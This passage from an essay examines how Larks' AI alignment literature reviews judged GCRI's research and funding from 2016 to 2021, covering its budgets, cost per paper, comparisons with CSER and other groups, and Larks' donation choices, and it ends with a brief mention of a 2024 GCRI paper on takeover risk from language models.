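In GCRI's entry, Larks gave no verdict on its most practical governance work that year. Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Baum's *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021) describes how managers, workers, investors, journalists and others can influence an AI company. One of its cases is Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that Google chose not to renew after its employees protested. *AI Certification* (2021), by Cihon and colleagues including Baum, deals with the difficulty of telling from outside whether a company follows the ethical principles it advertises. A certificate can help, but only if the company changes its practices to earn it. Cihon and colleagues recommend basing certification schemes on lasting criteria, such as ethics training for developers, and updating the technical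 criteria as AI changes.

Cihon, who was not on GCRI's staff, is the first author of both papers, so under Larks' first-author rule the GCRI entry had two papers on environmental ethics and none on how to govern AI companies.

### Why Larks came to value strategy research less

Larks preferred technical work from the start, writing in the 2016 review that "Mankind cannot live on strategy white papers alone". Larks argued that theorems build on each other, while a new overview tends to replace the old one. Still, Larks called both GCRI papers in that review hard to replace. A year later, Larks described MIRI's work as basically irreplaceable and GCRI's as more mainstream in that respect.

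In the 2018 review, Larks said explicitly that strategy papers would get less credit. Larks had found them helpful in earlier years, but fewer were now changing Larks' views. Larks added a second reason in the 2019 review and repeated it in 2020, which was that people interested in AI or working on it produce some strategy research anyway, without funding from safety donors. Larks exempted technical strategy, such as arguments over which alignment method is more promising, but GCRI did not do that kind of work.

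Excluding the surveys, Larks gave an opinion on all seven GCRI AI papers described in the 2016 to 2018 reviews, but on none of the seven described in the 2019 to 2021 reviews.

Whether a paper changes Larks' mind is a poor test of its value to other people, since Larks read far more of this literature than almost anyone. A primer on collective action is meant for newcomers. In the 2021 review, Larks did give another paper credit for helping such readers, praising *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, an overview by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, as an easy introduction for mainstream researchers while admitting that regular readers would find little new in it.

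AI researchers write essays about strategy in their spare time, but they rarely review a whole literature or catalogue 72 AGI projects, so that kind of work is harder to replace.

Other researchers also seem to have found GCRI's work useful. In the 2020 review, Larks cites a count by Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel, who found that GCRI had the second most citations for non-technical AI safety work from 2016 to 2020, behind FHI and ahead of the larger CSER. Publishing more tends to raise an organization's citation total, and GCRI published a lot, so the count is better evidence of reach than of quality.

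*Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* indirectly supports strategy research. Its author most admired Larks for drawing coherent theses about where the field was heading and where donors might give, which is itself non-technical strategy work, and considered this much harder than summarising a year of papers.

Larks also examined the two kinds of research unequally, and partly admitted it. In the 2019 review, Larks wrote that wordy papers were easier for a non-expert to evaluate than technical ones, but that the technical ones seemed much more valuable, and called this a paradox. In 2017 Larks wrote that a mathematical paper from MIRI seemed impressive, but added "I didn't really understand it". An essay on social choice doesn't get that benefit of the doubt, because any careful reader can find the weak step in its argument.

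Still, Larks did not apply the discount to every paper. He called Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* excellent in 2019, and *AI & Antitrust* by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield excellent in 2021. Aschenbrenner's model implies that faster growth can make humanity safer by shortening a dangerous period. Hua and Belfield found that OpenAI's promise to help a rival that gets close to AGI, rather than compete with it, might break European competition law. Both are strategy papers with a definite and surprising conclusion. GCRI's later AI papers mostly map out a topic or call for more attention to it, and Larks did not call any of them excellent.

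## GCRI's budget and Larks' donation decisions, year by year

GCRI appealed to Larks as an organization to fund mainly because its research was cheap. It spent $98,000 in 2015, while MIRI spent about $1.65 million. The table covers the first three reviews and the last. Larks did not state the dollar amount of any of these gifts.

| Review | GCRI's spending that year | Cash and pledges | Larks' donation decision |
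|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about $170,000 | not given | MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more to MIRI; a smaller gift to GCRI |
| 2017 | about $117,000 | not given | "Significant" gifts to MIRI and GCRI; a much smaller one to AI Impacts |
| 2018 | about $140,000 | about $280,000 | CHAI and GCRI |
| 2021 | $415,000 | about $600,000 | LTFF |

### From a small gift to a significant one

In the 2016 review, Larks named the five most valuable papers of the year, none of them by GCRI. MIRI wrote two and contributed to a third, and FHI wrote one with DeepMind. MIRI spent about $1.75 million that year and FHI about $1.4 million. Larks was more confident that FHI's work would be useful, but leaned towards MIRI because nobody else would do what MIRI did.

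The smaller gift to GCRI, which was clearly a small group, fits Larks' view that small groups lose their advantages as they grow. Large groups have already lost them, so Larks preferred to fund either small or large groups and was warier of funding growth from one to the other.

A year later GCRI's spending had fallen by almost a third, apparently because its grants from the US Department of Homeland Security had ended. Larks called the new figure "shockingly low considering their productivity". The 2017 review describes six GCRI papers from that year, including the first survey of AGI projects. Divided among those six, GCRI's spending was less than $20,000 per paper.

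The lost grants also made a donation easier to justify. GCRI had run on $170,000 the year before, so about the first $50,000 would only have replaced what it had lost. Its record was better evidence of how well it would use that money than of how well it would use money to expand.

GCRI also had less competition in 2017. Larks thought FHI would have been a strong candidate, but it had asked to stay out of the review. CHAI had enough money. MIRI had received $3.75 million over three years from Open Philanthropy, and had published nothing that year to match its big 2016 paper on logical uncertainty, though Larks still gave to it as a long-shot bet. The other candidates were GCRI, CSER and AI Impacts. AI Impacts had a budget of only around $60,000. CSER's annual budget was about £750,000, and its AI spending alone was more than twice GCRI's total spending.

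Larks moved GCRI from a smaller gift to a significant one partly because of its own output and partly because other candidates were missing. Another donor, who commented on the 2017 review, went the opposite way, having given to GCRI the year before and switched to MIRI after working there. The commenter still thought GCRI had improved and wanted both organizations to get more money.

### The comparison with CSER

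Larks explained the 2018 decision more fully than any other. Larks ruled out MIRI because it had stopped publishing most of its results, and Larks felt unable to donate in good faith without seeing them. At FHI, a donor had to fund a researcher's whole contract in advance, which raised the effective cost of hiring there. Larks gave some of the money to CHAI, whose work was impressive in both quality and volume.

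Larks then compared GCRI with CSER, since both worked on several existential risks and mainly produced strategy research. Larks thought GCRI looked significantly better because it had a far smaller budget and had not clearly produced less in total.

CSER's budget was around $1 million and GCRI had spent about $140,000, so CSER's output had to be worth about seven times as much to be equally good value. The 2018 review describes nine GCRI papers and eight items from CSER, including a popular science book and a modification that adds superintelligence to the computer game *Civilization V*. That is about $16,000 per GCRI paper and $125,000 per CSER item.

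Counting items is crude, and there are several ways in which this count could be unfair to CSER:

- CSER spent a lot of its money on other risks. If half of its 2018 budget went on AI, that was $500,000, which is still more than three and a half times GCRI's entire spending.
- Its researchers worked on papers that Larks listed elsewhere, including a large report on malicious uses of AI.
- It edited a special issue of a journal on existential risk, and plausibly claimed that many of the papers in it would not have existed otherwise.
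- It lobbied the British government, which Larks found hard to evaluate.

These would have to add up to a lot to close a sevenfold gap. I think Larks was right about the comparison, at least for the published work.

But the comparison with CSER shows only that GCRI was the better of two strategy groups to fund. It doesn't show that a dollar did more good at GCRI than at CHAI or Ought, a San Francisco non-profit, and Larks had said in the same review that strategy papers would now get less credit. Larks was torn about funding Ought but passed over it because its need for money seemed slightly less pressing.

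The published reasons are enough to explain the gift to GCRI, but what GCRI told Larks in confidence could still have been decisive.

### The plan to grow

In 2018 GCRI wanted to raise $1.5 million to cover the next three years. This was about $500,000 a year, more than three times its most recent annual spending. The money would let it employ its three key staff full time, with some left over for hiring.

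GCRI had about $280,000 in hand, including $250,000 from a single recent donation. Baum listed the work the donation would support in *GCRI Receives $250,000 Donation For AI Research And Outreach*. One project applied research on how groups govern shared resources, and another drew lessons for AI from the governance of other risks. GCRI would also find and train people who wanted to work on AI and other catastrophic risks, which was meant to help GCRI scale up.

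GCRI's runway depends on whether that donation is counted. With it, GCRI could last two years at its 2018 rate of spending, or a little under seven months at its target rate. Without it, GCRI had around $30,000, enough for two or three months at the 2018 rate. Larks wondered whether it was fair to include the donation, because some other organisations had reported their finances before their own December gifts came in. Either way, Larks concluded that GCRI was probably shorter of money than most of the groups in the review. GCRI could cut the hours of its part-time staff, so it was not about to close.

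Larks considered full-time contracts for existing researchers a relatively low-risk way for GCRI to grow, since it already knew what they could do. AI Impacts, by contrast, planned to grow mostly by hiring new people. It had spent about $90,000 on two part-time employees in 2018 and planned to spend $360,000 in 2019. Larks saw this as significantly riskier, noted that AI Impacts already had over $400,000 to fund the expansion, and gave it nothing that year.

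But Baum was the first author of eight of the nine papers from 2018 and already worked full time, so extra money would mostly buy more time from people who had contributed much less to the output that made GCRI look productive. They may have contributed less only because they worked fewer hours, but the review has no figures on that.

Larks also worried that GCRI's high productivity might be due in large part to its founders, and that productivity would fall towards the average as the group grew. By the reasoning of the 2016 review, a $500,000 budget would also move GCRI into the middle range that Larks least liked to fund.

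GCRI grew, spending $300,000 in 2020 and $415,000 in 2021, but it had not reached its target by 2021. AI Impacts never reached $360,000. Its spending peaked at $316,000 in 2019 and fell to $240,000 in 2021, when it was down to one or two people for most of the year. This fits Larks' guess about which plan was riskier, but GCRI did not follow the low-risk plan very closely, because part of its growth came from new people, such as McKenna Fitzgerald and Andrea Owe.

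GCRI produced less per dollar in 2021 than in 2018, but the size of the drop depends on what one counts. Across everything in Larks' entries, the cost per item rose from about $16,000 in 2018 to $75,000 in 2020 and $69,000 in 2021. But by 2021 Larks was covering work on other risks only very cursorily, which probably explains some of the drop. AI papers are a fairer measure. There were three in 2018 and five in 2021, or seven with the two that Peter Cihon led and Baum co-wrote. Spending had roughly tripled, so the drop in AI papers per dollar was much smaller than the full count suggests.

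The new staff also made GCRI less dependent on Baum. He was an author of all five AI papers in the 2021 entry but first author of only one. Fitzgerald led the second survey, and Owe led two of the ethics papers. Larks' fear that GCRI depended entirely on its founder was reasonable in 2018 but looks weaker by 2021. However, Larks gave no opinion on the quality of Owe's papers.

### What other funders thought

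Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, gave GCRI some money in 2018 after winning a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and a random draw decides who directs the whole pot. Someone who puts in 5% of the money has a 5% chance of winning, so on average each person directs as much as they put in, but only the winner needs to spend weeks investigating charities. Gleave therefore had more reason than most small donors to research charities carefully.

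He liked GCRI's work on nuclear war, which Larks did not feel qualified to judge. He also advised GCRI to focus more on quality and less on quantity. Larks found this plausible, and GCRI replied that it was paying attention to the issue and had made institutional changes.

This advice matters because Larks' case for GCRI was about volume. Larks repeatedly called GCRI prolific and praised its ratio of output to budget, which looks better if a group publishes many slight papers. But GCRI compares well with CSER even after a large discount for quality. If only three of GCRI's nine papers in 2018 were worth having, while everything from CSER was, each good GCRI paper would have cost about $47,000, still well under half of CSER's $125,000 per item. The advice is a bigger problem when comparing GCRI with technical groups, because one excellent technical paper may be worth more than any number of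 competent overviews.

Gleave's advice also complicates the later figures. If GCRI followed it, we would expect fewer papers, and the rising cost per paper would be partly deliberate. We could tell by checking whether the papers got better, but Larks stopped giving verdicts on GCRI's AI papers after 2018, so the reviews don't show whether they did.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest funder is the investor Jaan Tallinn, was one of the bigger sources of money for this kind of work by 2021, when it gave away about $19.4 million. GCRI was not among the seven largest recipients, which each got at least $1 million. Its absence is weak evidence of what the fund thought of GCRI, since $1 million would have covered nearly three years of GCRI's planned budget. One of the seven, ALLFED, got $1.2 million for its work on feeding people after a global disaster. In the 2017 review, Larks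 had singled out work on that subject by David Denkenberger, ALLFED's founder, as some of the most valuable GCRI had produced.

### Why the money went to the LTFF in 2021

By the 2021 review, GCRI no longer looked short of money. It had around $600,000 in cash and pledges and planned to spend around $350,000 in 2022. That was enough for about 21 months, a little over Larks' threshold of about 18 months.

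But GCRI's runway only passed 18 months because GCRI planned to spend less. The same money would have lasted 1.4 years at its 2021 spending, and 1.2 years at the $500,000 a year it had hoped for in 2018. Runway is a weak measure of need in this respect, because a charity that cuts its plans when it can't raise enough gets a longer runway and looks less needy. Larks' entry doesn't give a reason for GCRI's cut, though Robert de Neufville had just left, which may account for some of it.

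Larks gave the money to the LTFF and named the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, as the probable second choice. Larks did not mention GCRI in explaining the decision, but wrote that many of the organisations doing the best research were for-profit companies or already had strong funding for their plans, and that others disclosed too little to evaluate. GCRI had disclosed enough, so Larks may have considered it well funded or may not have thought its research was among the best. The entry on GCRI was also less favourable than earlier ones. Larks no longer praised its output relative to its budget, and thought it was a stretch for GCRI to link the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol to global genocide in a statement.

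The choice probably had more to do with the LTFF than with GCRI. In 2017 Larks noted that the fund had made one smallish AI safety grant and kept the other 96% of its money. The fund got new managers in 2018, but Larks doubted this would solve the problem. Larks also turned down the chance to give through another grant-maker that year, preferring to evaluate organisations directly.

The Long-Term Future Fund was far more active three years later. Its report *May 2021* (2021) listed 27 grants worth about $1.65 million since the previous November. The fund expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021, up from $1.4 million in 2020, and said it had a funding gap. Larks put the fund's grants for the year at about $4.96 million, with 85% of the money going to grants Larks would have made. The largest grant, $572,000 for forecasting research, exceeded GCRI's budget. Gleave was by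 then one of the fund's managers.

Larks most valued the fund's support for individual safety researchers, and wanted it to have enough money that a skilled person could confidently make a career out of its grants. In 2018, Larks had already planned to start rewarding individual researchers for useful work they had done. GCRI's advising programme also helped newcomers, but it could not pay people to do years of technical research.

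Larks was less strict about disclosure in 2021 than in 2018, when MIRI received no donation because outsiders could not see its work. The LTFF's website was missing 55 grants worth about $3.5 million, and the fund had begun to let people apply anonymously. Larks criticised both at length but donated anyway, because the fund's managers had privately shared adequate information. Readers without that information had a harder choice, and those who cared mostly about seeing where the money went had better reason to pick GCRI, which was open about its finances and published nearly everything it did.

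### After 2021

The 2021 review appears to be Larks' last, although Larks had hoped to hire an assistant for the next one. GCRI continued to work on AI. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024), Baum compared the abilities an AI might need to take over the world with those of language models at the time. He found that the models fell well short, but thought future ones might pose some risk, partly because experts disagreed about the limits of deep learning. He recommended that governments watch for warning signs and be ready to act more aggressively if any appeared.
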